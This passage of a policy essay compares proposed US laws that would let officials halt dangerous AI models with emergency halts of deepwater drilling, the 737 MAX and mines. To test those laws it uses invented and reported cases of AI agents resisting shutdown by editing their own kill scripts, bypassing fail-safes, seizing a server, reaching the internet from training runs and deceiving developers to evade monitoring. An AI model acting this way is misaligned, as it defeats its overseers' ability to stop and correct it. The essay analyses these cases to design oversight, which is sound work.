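Lawmakers have also produced less developed proposals. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, as Lau and colleagues report. An outline can settle broad aims but leaves most of the details for later, and the largest differences between the two July bills come from details such as when a court may act and what happens if an official fails to reply.

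California's recommendations, published on 18 November, contain two ideas that would improve the federal bills. One is that an order must use the least restrictive measure that is sufficient. This is stricter than the proportionality rule in the AI Kill Switch Act, because a measure can be proportionate to a grave incident and still go further than necessary. In the water-plant example, officials might consider a full shutdown proportionate to the threat of mass poisoning, even though a filter on the model's code would be enough to remove that threat.

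California could also use its power only if a company refused to act itself, so a company that had already withdrawn a dangerous model would not face an order. An official would have to document the refusal before issuing one. The FRONTIER Act also gives a company a chance to fix the fault first, but the secretary can skip that step in an emergency. Under California's condition, a company might avoid an order by agreeing to act and then doing so slowly or badly. The state would need to set a short deadline and treat a missed one as a refusal.

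A California halt power would probably survive the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The three areas closed to the states do not clearly include emergency shutdowns, and the clause that makes section 8 the only lawful procedure binds federal officials, not governors. But the July text might prevent the state from requiring outside checks of whether a developer's shutdown controls work, because those checks resemble the audits it would bar. Trahan's floor would allow a tougher state rule on such checks.

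If both the federal government and California had halt powers, a company could satisfy one and still be under an order from the other. If one government refused to order a necessary halt, the other could still act. But more officials would also be able to threaten a company. Since developers cannot always separate users by location, a California order might shut a model down far beyond the state.

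### Chances of passage

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If neither bill passes by then, both will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu will be better placed to push for his, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and will control the House from January.

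Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. They count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

President Trump could also veto it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. He sees some signs that kill switches might attract majorities of that size, but is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*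 (2026) expects openings for bipartisan bills, though their scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act, he would give up the freedom to halt dangerous models through the export rules, which worked within an evening in June without a hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act would give his administration a new power and leave the old ones in place. He might therefore find that bill easier to sign, although it would do less to prevent another halt like the one in June.

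## What should have to be shown before an order is issued?

Each proposal has a trigger, the facts that officials must establish before they can halt a model. The FRONTIER Act relies on a forecast of mass harm, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened. In October 2026, Politico published a third text, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, explains that this draft also relies on a forecast, though the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge before it could halt anything.

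### The triggers side by side

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | A "foreseeable and material" risk that is also "imminent" | A foreseeable and imminent risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Amount of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; none for some events |
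| Cause | Help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without human oversight; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control | Unintended conduct by the model, sabotage of a shutdown, concealment or loss of control |

The figures of 50 people and a billion dollars come from SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Assembly's analysis of that bill calls its approach "very light-touch". Setting the figures too high in a disclosure law means the public learns about fewer risks, whereas in a halt law it could prevent officials from acting at all. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading AI companies have recently disclosed has caused a billion dollars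 of damage or widespread deaths. Officials would therefore have to predict greater harm than any of those incidents caused.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the harm must also come from a single incident. If criminals used a model to steal $2 million from each of a thousand small firms, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might treat the thefts as a thousand separate incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such rule. It also counts economic damage, which could include lost business, whereas the FRONTIER Act counts only property damage or loss.

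### "Foreseeable", "material" and "imminent"

A harm is foreseeable if an informed person could anticipate it, even if it is unlikely. Foreseeability is easy to show because developers' safety plans discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The FRONTIER Act requires that the risk be material, which roughly means large enough to affect a sensible person's decision, and that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. It sets no numerical threshold for either. The Act excludes risks from information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook could not trigger an order. But this exclusion does not address information that is available only from other AI models. Anthropic's best argument in June was that several weaker models had found the same flaws as Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have had to argue that the help was "publicly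 available" or that the model's contribution was not material, and a court could rule either way on both points.

"Imminent" is the hardest of the three to interpret. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but doesn't say how near the harm must be. A gas leak, for example, is a present risk even if it doesn't cause an explosion for a month. If the secretary only has to show that the risk exists today, "imminent" adds almost nothing to "foreseeable". If she has to show that people are about to get hurt, she can act only in a real emergency, but may be unable to act on a serious danger that is developing slowly.

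None of the texts states how likely the harm must be, and no single percentage would suit every order. Customers lose service whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Let *K* be the total cost of the order, *H* the harm it would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that it is. The order is worth issuing when

$$p > \frac{K}{H}$$

If a danger would do a billion dollars of damage, a filter on one capability that costs customers 20 million dollars is worth imposing when the danger has more than a 2 per cent chance of being real. A two-week shutdown, at the invented cost of 50 million dollars a day used earlier, would cost 700 million, so the probability would have to exceed 70 per cent. For an epidemic that would do 100 billion dollars of harm, a probability above 0.7 per cent would justify the same shutdown.

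Officials should need stronger evidence for a drastic order than for a mild one against the same danger. The FRONTIER Act requires the same finding whether the secretary blocks one customer or stops everything. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to this standard because it requires an order to be proportionate to the incident.

### Three invented cases

In the first case, an agent running on a commercial model is sorting a company's invoices when an engineer tells it to stop. The agent edits the script that would have ended its session and keeps working for six minutes, until she cuts the power. It has harmed nobody. Something similar has apparently happened. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a "kill switch" and bypassed several fail-safes, so someone had to stop it manually.

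In the second, a user gets past a released model's filters. The model guides him step by step in growing a dangerous virus and helps him fix mistakes that textbooks do not discuss. He has no laboratory training and is still months from succeeding.

The third case concerns a model halfway through training. Over two weeks, its success rate at writing working attacks on industrial control software rises from 5 to 60 per cent. The model runs only on its developer's machines, and nobody has misused it.

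| Case | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent resists shutdown | Probably no order | Probably no order | Order possible at once |
| Model helps a novice | Order likely | Order possible, if the judge finds the risk imminent | Probably no order before ten deaths |
| Dangerous skill rises in training | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" | Probably no order | No order |

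The agent that resists shutdown is covered by the AI Kill Switch Act, because the text in the U.S. House of Representatives lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an incident, with no minimum harm. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both mention escape from control, but only as a possible cause of mass harm, and leaving invoices unsorted falls far short of harm on the scale of 50 deaths. That assessment could change if the same model were also good at breaking into hospital computer systems.

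The novice's case, by contrast, fits the FRONTIER Act better than the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act was designed for this kind of danger, and the secretary could argue that the risk is present because other people may be using the same bypass. The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to apply because nobody has died and the model has done what its user asked. A lawyer could claim that the model was pursuing a goal its developer never intended, but on that reading every successful jailbreak would count as a loss of control. If officials had to wait for ten deaths, the virus might already be spreading, and halting the model would not stop it.

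The AI Kill Switch Act does not apply in the training case, since it excludes structured testing and systems that outsiders cannot use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use, a power that may not cover training.

The FRONTIER Act covers development, but "imminent" is hard to apply to a training run, because any harm depends on whether the developer finishes the model, adds safeguards, releases it and protects the weights from theft. If the harm has to be close, the secretary may have to wait until the release, which will be too late if the developer publishes the weights that day. If the risk only has to exist, she could halt almost any model with a dangerous skill. Courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, but that principle doesn't decide between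 the two readings. The looser one makes "imminent" nearly redundant, and the stricter one limits "development" to unusual cases, such as the OpenAI agents that tried to reach the internet from training runs in May.

A better test is how soon officials will lose the chance to prevent the harm. For a well-contained training run, they might have until the planned release date, which leaves time for a proper hearing and makes an emergency order unnecessary. If a run's agents keep finding ways onto the internet, officials might have only until tonight. The FRONTIER Act offers little in the slower case. An IVO can recommend fixes and the company has to reply within 14 days, but the bill apparently sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. An honest secretary who is worried about a training run would have to either call the risk imminent or let the run continue.

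### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports one of his objections, that the draft would require a judge to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm of leaving the model running. A judge who has found an imminent risk of 50 deaths is unlikely to overlook that harm. The omission would matter more in a doubtful case, where the company has exact figures for its losses and the government has only an estimated probability of harm.

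Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded on 18 October. According to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), he promised the company would re-examine the risk thresholds, clarify how the government could block a model and propose requirements for evaluators. The only fault he reportedly conceded outright was the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough".

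Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI takes a milder view. CNA quotes him as calling Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies have done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The harm figures in the two bills are almost identical, so they can't be why he ranks the draft lower. His more specific complaint is that evaluators would need no licence under the draft.

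David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected from the other side, warning that a lower threshold for calling a system a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, iXBT reports. This threshold decides which companies the law covers, whereas Calvin's objection concerns when the government may stop them. According to Quartz (2026), the June framework behind Anthropic's draft sets the computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. But to be covered, a company would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, which should exclude most start-ups.

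Hashim sees the draft as an attempt by a company to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. This seems a fair explanation of the draft's caution about wrongful halts. Calvin worries more about necessary halts that never happen, and changing the 50-death figure would not resolve that disagreement.

### Triggers that are too loose or too tight

The AI Kill Switch Act defines loss of control as a model pursuing, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A shopping assistant that books a hotel the user did not request might qualify. If every large developer has dozens of qualifying incidents a year, which seems possible given OpenAI's record, an official can find one at whichever company she wants to punish. The proportionality rule does not prevent her from choosing that company, because it only limits what she can do to it.

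A tight trigger makes this harder but leaves out some real dangers. According to press reports, Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. The government might therefore be unable to block a model that taught people to make a nerve agent capable of killing 500. Anthropic's June framework also lists AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk, according to Quartz, but this is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model. Hashim says the draft has other provisions on automated AI research.

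A narrow trigger can also weaken the exclusivity clause. The FRONTIER Act bars officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid the Act's procedure could use the export rules again by describing the danger as serious but not imminent, or by citing foreign espionage, as Lutnick did in June. A company could argue that imminent risk was the real ground, but would have to prove it in court.

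Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by tying each trigger to the measures it allows. Sabotage of a shutdown command, even if harmless, could justify suspending the agents involved and preserving the logs for a few days. A full shutdown would still require a forecast of mass harm. An official could then respond to an early warning without gaining the power to take a company's main product offline over a harmless incident.

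### Where the evidence would come from

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe that one had happened. These incidents include:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk.

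*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four require no harm, yet the government could still act only on large events. In the July break-in, for example, the agents seized OpenAI's internal server. If that was a loss of control, which the Act does not define, the company would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. The report would have warned officials in time, but they probably would still have lacked grounds for an order.

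IVOs would provide a second source. The Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain one and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, and would have to refer a model to the secretary within 72 hours of determining that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that its benefits did not outweigh its dangers. The 72 hours begin only when the IVO reaches this conclusion, which may take weeks. The referral is therefore better suited to a danger that emerges gradually than to an attack like July's, which developed within hours.

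The secretary can also halt the models of smaller frontier developers, which have no IVO. For those models, she would depend on incident reports, tips from the public and the government's own tests.

### Would an outside finding prevent a pretext?

The secretary could issue a provisional order without a referral or a technical assessment. She must consult her under secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. The government's testers at CAISI also work for her department, so their support would be weak evidence that she issued an order in good faith.

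A law could require a finding from an independent body before an order is issued. A comparable rule might well have stopped the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in February. An outside evaluator would have had little reason to support it, since the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models. But Commerce could probably have met a loose version of the rule in June, because it already had Amazon's report of a real bypass. Almost every model has some fault that an evaluator could confirm.

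The evaluator would therefore have to determine whether the fault lets someone do harm on the scale in the statute that they could not do as easily without this model. Running the same test on competing models would also give judges the comparison they need to detect selective enforcement. Those results might have shown why Commerce singled out Anthropic in June, which Just Security found unclear at the time.

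If the law always required outside confirmation before an order, a slow or compromised evaluator could block a necessary one. The law could instead let the secretary issue a provisional order on her own evidence, which would expire after ten days unless an outside body confirmed the danger. A dishonest order could still spoil a product launch, but it would last ten days instead of 45.

### Unreliable tests and paid evaluators

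Anthropic (2026) calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young" in its June framework. One problem is that models behave differently from one attempt to the next. In the water-plant example, the attack worked in four tries out of ten. An evaluator who tried it once would have a 60 per cent chance of missing it, but one who made ten independent attempts would have a chance of less than 1 per cent. The secretary should therefore have to state how many attempts the evaluators made and whether any succeeded.

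False alarms are also a problem when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of the models that evaluators test are dangerous enough to halt, and the test correctly classifies 90 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones. A model that fails the test has only a 32 per cent chance of being dangerous, because safe models are so much more common. The probability rises to 81 per cent if a second evaluator also finds a danger, and falls back to 5 per cent if the second finds nothing. By the earlier formula, 5 per cent could still justify a cheap filter against a billion-dollar attack, but not a two-week shutdown.

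These figures depend on the evaluators making independent mistakes. If two bodies use the same flawed test, their agreement does not make the result much more reliable.

The way evaluators would be paid is another reason for doubt. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with Commerce and certify their own qualifications, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But an evaluator who finds too many dangers may lose the next contract. Bullock expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available", Hashim reports. The proposals Cimino has promised include measures against developers shopping around for lenient auditors.

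The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose their evaluators, but an IVO would need a licence and could lose it for approving a dangerous model. The Act would generally protect an IVO from lawsuits if it missed a danger that led to a catastrophe, but would not clearly protect it if a developer sued over a false alarm. A cautious IVO might therefore see a legal reason not to report a suspected danger. Congress could fix this by also protecting good-faith referrals, and it could weaken the commercial pressure by having Commerce assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers.

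If Commerce chose the evaluators, though, a dishonest secretary could also keep asking new ones until one called the model dangerous. The FRONTIER Act already lets her department order extra assessments to check earlier findings. If each evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, and their mistakes are independent, asking five of them gives her a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At a hearing, she would apparently not have to hand over a government test that found no danger if she chose not to rely on it. A rule requiring her to disclose every test of the model would make repeated attempts much harder to hide.

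## What happened when regulators halted other industries?

American regulators have long had the power to stop drilling, flying and mining immediately when lives are in danger. In 2010 the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, lost in court within four weeks, and then imposed the same halt again. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after dozens of other countries had done so. Mine inspectors have a much narrower version of this power, which they can use on the spot.

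### Twenty-five days to an injunction

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. Oil poured from BP's well, almost 5,000 feet below the surface, for nearly three months. President Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May, the day after publishing his report, Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 that crews were already drilling.

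Salazar relied on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which covers threats of "serious, irreparable, or immediate" harm to life, property or the environment. Because of the word "or", the harm does not have to be immediate. This test is easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which sued on 7 June, supplied boats to nearly all the companies drilling the 33 wells, as the appeals judge Leslie Southwick (2013) recounted in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. Like Legion LegalTech in 2026, it depended on a business that the government had stopped. The drilling companies needed the department's permits for their next wells, which may explain why a supplier rather than a driller led the case.

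Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the drilling moratorium on 22 June 2010, a day after the hearing in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He accepted that a halt based on a rational reading of the evidence could be justified, but thought the department had not explained why it needed one this broad. Its report discussed the extra risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, yet the moratorium began at 500 feet. Most of the permitted rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion, and nothing showed that officials had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new rules.

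The government did have some test results for blowout preventers, the valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. Their blades, which are meant to cut through the drill pipe, failed on three of six rigs in one study and on 7.5 per cent of 214 pipe samples in another. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. He could not see how the results proved a danger at 500 feet.

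The answer depends on whether other rigs share the fault. If a careless crew caused the accident, officials learn little from it about other rigs, but if common equipment failed, they learn a lot. Nobody knew the cause in June, because the blowout preventer was still on the seabed. Salazar made this argument much better in July, in the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). He pointed out that only a few manufacturers made blowout preventers, and that tests of the ones on BP's relief wells had revealed unexpected problems.

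Feldman ruled 25 days after the moratorium began. If the moratorium had been a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, it could have run for another 20 days before a court could examine the evidence.

### What the experts had reviewed

The summary of Salazar's report recommended the moratorium and then stated that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". The experts had reviewed 22 safety recommendations in the body of the report, but nobody had asked them to review the moratorium. Five of the seven publicly rejected a blanket halt, as did three other experts the department had consulted.

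The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the misleading passage to hurried overnight editing. At 11:38 p.m. on 26 May, Salazar's adviser Steve Black sent the White House a draft with the moratorium on the first page and the sentence about peer review on the second, after the list of safety recommendations. At 2:13 a.m. a White House aide sent back two edited versions, both with the sentence directly after the moratorium.

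Black told investigators that he had checked the final text and never thought a reader might misunderstand it. Every Interior official they interviewed denied intending to mislead. Three of the reviewers said they believed it was a mistake, though one added that he did not know. The inspector general concluded that the White House edit had created the false impression, but did not find that anyone had intended it. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *New Debate Over Administration's Gulf Drilling Ban* (2010), she also found that the department had "not definitively violated" the law on the quality of government information. Southwick describes the findings more harshly, saying they showed that White House officials had "inappropriately modified" the report.

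Deliberate or not, the edit made it look as though experts supported a political decision. The inspector general's report came out in November, after the moratorium had ended, but the experts had corrected the record much sooner. Salazar's department apologised to them in writing on 3 June, a week after publishing its own report.

The experts could object quickly because they knew what they had reviewed and were free to write to senators about it. An evaluator who tested a model under a confidentiality agreement might have to stay silent if an official exaggerated the results. A halt law could reduce this risk by giving the company and the court the evaluator's own report, along with any draft the evaluator approved.

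### The same halt again

On the day he lost in court, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order within days. Six days after the ruling, one of his assistant secretaries told industry representatives at a meeting that a second moratorium was coming. A lawyer for one drilling company took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting, even though the ruling allowed companies to resume. On 8 July the appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's injunction, because the department had not shown that anybody was about to drill.

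Salazar replaced the moratorium on 12 July, 20 days after the injunction. The new order applied to certain drilling equipment instead of wells below a certain depth, as the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* emphasised. It would last until 30 November. Salazar now gave three reasons:

- investigators did not yet know the causes of the accident;
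- the industry had no reliable way to stop a deepwater blowout;
- the BP spill was using so much clean-up equipment that there might not be enough for another.

Southwick nevertheless describes the new moratorium as the same "in scope and substance". The department pointed to 618 new documents totaling more than 6,000 pages. Feldman found that material available before 28 May had anticipated nearly every statement in the new order.

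Salazar's decision can fairly be defended. Feldman had objected to a missing explanation, and Salazar then gave a better one. Oil was still flowing when he issued the new order, and the shortage of clean-up equipment was a good reason to avoid a second spill, whatever had caused the first. But if officials can fix a defective order by adding reasons, they can keep an industry closed while judges examine each version.

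The replacement also prevented an appeals court from deciding whether the first moratorium was lawful. In the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010), the majority dismissed the government's appeal as moot because that moratorium no longer existed. Judge James Dennis dissented, calling the two moratoria "almost identical" and arguing for a ruling because the same dispute could recur and escape review again. Commerce left Anthropic's customers with similar uncertainty in 2026 when it withdrew the export order before a judge had ruled.

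Feldman later held the government in contempt for its "determined disregard" of his injunction and awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in legal costs. The appeals court reversed him in 2013, with one judge dissenting. Southwick wrote for the majority that Feldman had stopped the government from enforcing the first moratorium but had not forbidden a new one. He added that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had ruled that the law did not allow a six-month halt at all.

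Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order. They might submit a larger file, as Salazar did. Judges would have to ask what had changed since the first order and ignore documents that repeated what officials already knew. The Supreme Court imposed a comparable limit on repeated suspensions of securities trading in 1978.

Salazar ended the halt on 12 October, seven weeks early. By then BP had sealed the well, clean-up crews were available again, and the department had written new safety rules. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* required each company to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout. It also required each chief executive to certify that the company was following the rules. These conditions addressed the danger, unlike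 a promise of free computing power.

"Punitive", Feldman's word for the moratorium, seems too strong. The moratorium covered at least nineteen companies besides BP, and officials lifted it once most of their stated concerns had eased. An official who wanted to punish one company would not normally stop its competitors from working too. The stronger criticism is that the order hurt dozens of businesses that had not caused the accident, and that officials had not properly justified it when they issued it.

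### The 737 MAX

Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes one of the group's lawyers, David Guest, answering Feldman's question about airplanes. Guest argued that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. Nine years later, the FAA had to decide whether to ground a fleet, and at first it chose to wait.

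On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA responded by changing the flight manual's instructions for what pilots should do if the tail control that tilts the nose moves by itself. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

The next day, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), the FAA told foreign regulators that it had sent staff to help the investigation. On 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency had found no basis for grounding the plane. That evening the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended flights anyway. Its stated reason, in *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), was that similar causes "cannot be excluded".

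Canada followed on 13 March, citing new satellite data that suggested similarities between the crashes. The United States acted a few hours later. According to AIN (2019), President Trump announced the order at about 2:30 p.m., when American, Southwest and United were the last airlines still flying the plane.

The FAA attributed the change to new evidence. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the grounding order, cites wreckage that showed how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, together with better satellite tracking data. The agency claimed only that similarities between the two crashes made a shared cause possible and worth investigating. Both regulators acted on a possibility, but they differed over how much evidence they needed before treating it as an emergency.

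A second crash can be strong evidence of a design flaw even before anyone examines the wreckage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sound design crashes once in 5 million flights and a flawed one once in 250,000, and that the fleet makes 250,000 flights after the first crash. The chance of a second crash in that time is about 5 per cent for the sound design and 63 per cent for the flawed one. If officials put the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent before the second crash, they should raise it to about 76 per cent afterwards. This seems enough to ground a plane whose passengers can take other flights.

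The FAA had the legal power it needed to ground the planes. Federal law allows its administrator to issue an order with immediate effect once he decides that an air safety emergency exists, without getting a judge's approval or predicting how many people will die. The grounding order let planes already in the air land and allowed flights without passengers, for example to reach a storage site. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

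No third MAX crashed during the three days before the order, but this was partly luck. The longer delay was the 132 days between the crashes, when changing the manual did not prevent the second one. The FAA's legal power to act within an hour could not make up for poor oversight. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as well as Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness.

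The grounding lasted 20 months, although some people had expected a simple software fix to return the plane to service quickly, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). The order had no expiry date, and the FAA repeatedly refused to promise one. But it published the proposed design changes and gave the public 45 days to comment. The FAA (2021) records that regulators from Canada, Europe and Brazil helped evaluate pilot training. Boeing and the airlines therefore knew what they had to repair, and outside specialists could judge whether the FAA's demands concerned safety. An open-ended AI order without this scrutiny would be much easier to abuse, and even one issued in good faith could outlast the model's commercial life.

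### An inspector inside the mine

Section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 lets a Labor Department inspector halt work in a mine. If she finds an imminent danger, such as methane building up around an electrical fault, she must determine how far it extends and order everyone out of that area except the people needed to deal with it. She does not need permission from her superiors or a court. The order ends when an inspector determines that the danger and its causes are gone.

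The Act defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. This is clearer than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" because it compares the time until the harm with the time needed to fix the problem. A dangerous model due for release in two weeks would meet this test if adding safeguards would take three weeks and the developer planned to release it anyway. A well-contained model with six months of training left would not meet it.

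A mine operator has 30 days to challenge the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of the Labor Department. Miners' representatives can also bring a challenge, including when they think an inspector has lifted an order too soon. The commission must promptly offer a hearing, but neither it nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime. Judges also give inspectors a good deal of latitude. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), which concerned an earlier mining law, a federal appeals court held that it had to uphold an inspector's decision unless there was evidence that he had abused his discretion.

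Mine operators are therefore poorly protected against a wrongful order in its first days. This is tolerable mainly because the damage is usually limited. An inspector can close one tunnel while the rest of the mine keeps working, and can reopen that tunnel the same day if the air clears. Miners who lose work are entitled to pay for the rest of their shift and up to four hours of the next one, even if the order was wrong. The 2026 AI bills contain nothing comparable for a developer's customers.

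A similar power for AI could let an evaluator with access to a developer's systems stop one test or one group of agents for a day. After OpenAI's agents seized a server in July 2026, an evaluator with this power could have kept the cyber tests suspended without having to predict 50 deaths. The developer could still have sold its public models.

### Who decided, on what evidence

| | Drilling moratorium | 737 MAX | Mine Act order |
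|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Interior secretary, with the White House | Acting head of the FAA | Inspector at the mine |
| Evidence | One disaster with an unknown cause | Two crashes with similar flight data | Conditions the inspector can see or measure |
| Who had to stop | Operators of 33 wells, plus anyone planning a new one | Every airline flying the model in the US | One operator, often in one area |
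| Review | Injunction after 25 days, then a new halt | Petition to an appeals court within 60 days | Prompt hearing before an independent commission |
| Duration | About 4½ months, with a 20-day gap | 20 months | Until the danger is gone |

Officials closer to the president decided the more disruptive halts. Senior officials can weigh the effects on a whole industry, but they also have more political reasons to act or to wait. A mine inspector has less to gain from a false finding, and the operator's staff can check her methane reading within minutes. That check matters more than her rank, because a dishonest official would have to lie about something that other people can measure and disprove.

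### Why these cases only partly fit AI

A model's danger is harder to observe than the dangers in these other industries. Crash investigators had wreckage and satellite data, which Boeing did not control. Most of the evidence about an AI model is on its developer's computers, and outsiders can test the model only while they have access. Grounding the MAX did not stop foreign regulators from studying it, but the June export order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute in the middle of its tests. An AI order should therefore normally preserve evaluators' access. Without it, the people best placed to show that the order was wrong may be unable to do so.

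Aviation officials also know roughly how often a sound aircraft crashes. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a frontier model with adequate safeguards contributes to mass harm, so an AI official can't do the equivalent of the second-crash calculation with much confidence. The drilling and aviation halts both followed deaths, whereas the FRONTIER Act is meant to allow action before anyone has died. This makes its orders more valuable when they are right but harder to check.

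In one respect, though, a halt would be easier to justify for AI than for drilling. Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, so a dangerous ability found in one copy will usually exist in the others. Officials would not have to argue, as Salazar did, that an accident on one rig revealed a danger on other rigs with different crews. They would still need separate evidence to halt another company's model, because a bypass that works on one model might fail on another. Even the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

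The small number of AI developers makes favouritism easier. Salazar's moratorium affected so many businesses that about 40 companies joined Hornbeck's lawsuit. A halt of one frontier model would hit a single developer, and its competitors would have strong reasons not to sue. Apart from the developer, those with an interest in suing would mostly be customers, so a law that allowed only the developer to challenge an order would remove a useful check.

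Regulators in other industries have had conflicts of interest too. The offshore drilling law requires the Interior Department to both encourage and police drilling, and some of the environmental groups in the Hornbeck case accused the department's drilling regulator of corruption. But officials judging an AI model may also be its customers, seeking better contract terms from the developer. The Pentagon case shows how a customer's dispute with a developer can turn into a claim about security. A government that depends on a model also has a reason to keep it running when it should be stopped, or to stop everyone else from using it.

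In June 2026, Commerce had a reasonable case for letting selected companies and federal agencies resume using Mythos 5 before others, because it helped with cyber defence. But such an exemption could hide a choice made for the government's convenience. The official should have to list every exempt user and explain why the danger does not apply to them, or why cutting them off would cause greater harm.

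## Should a judge approve the order first or review it afterwards?

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would require a judge to authorise a halt before it takes effect. Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, an order takes effect at once and a court reviews it afterwards. American surveillance law combines the two approaches. In an emergency, officials may start a wiretap immediately, but they must stop within a week unless a judge approves it.

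### The AEGIS draft

Under the draft, the commerce secretary would approve a request in writing and then ask the federal district court in Washington to halt the model. Commerce could not act alone even after finding an imminent danger, Business Today reports. The court could stop a developer from using a model internally as well as from releasing it. The government could not destroy the model or its data, so a company that later won its case could restart the model.

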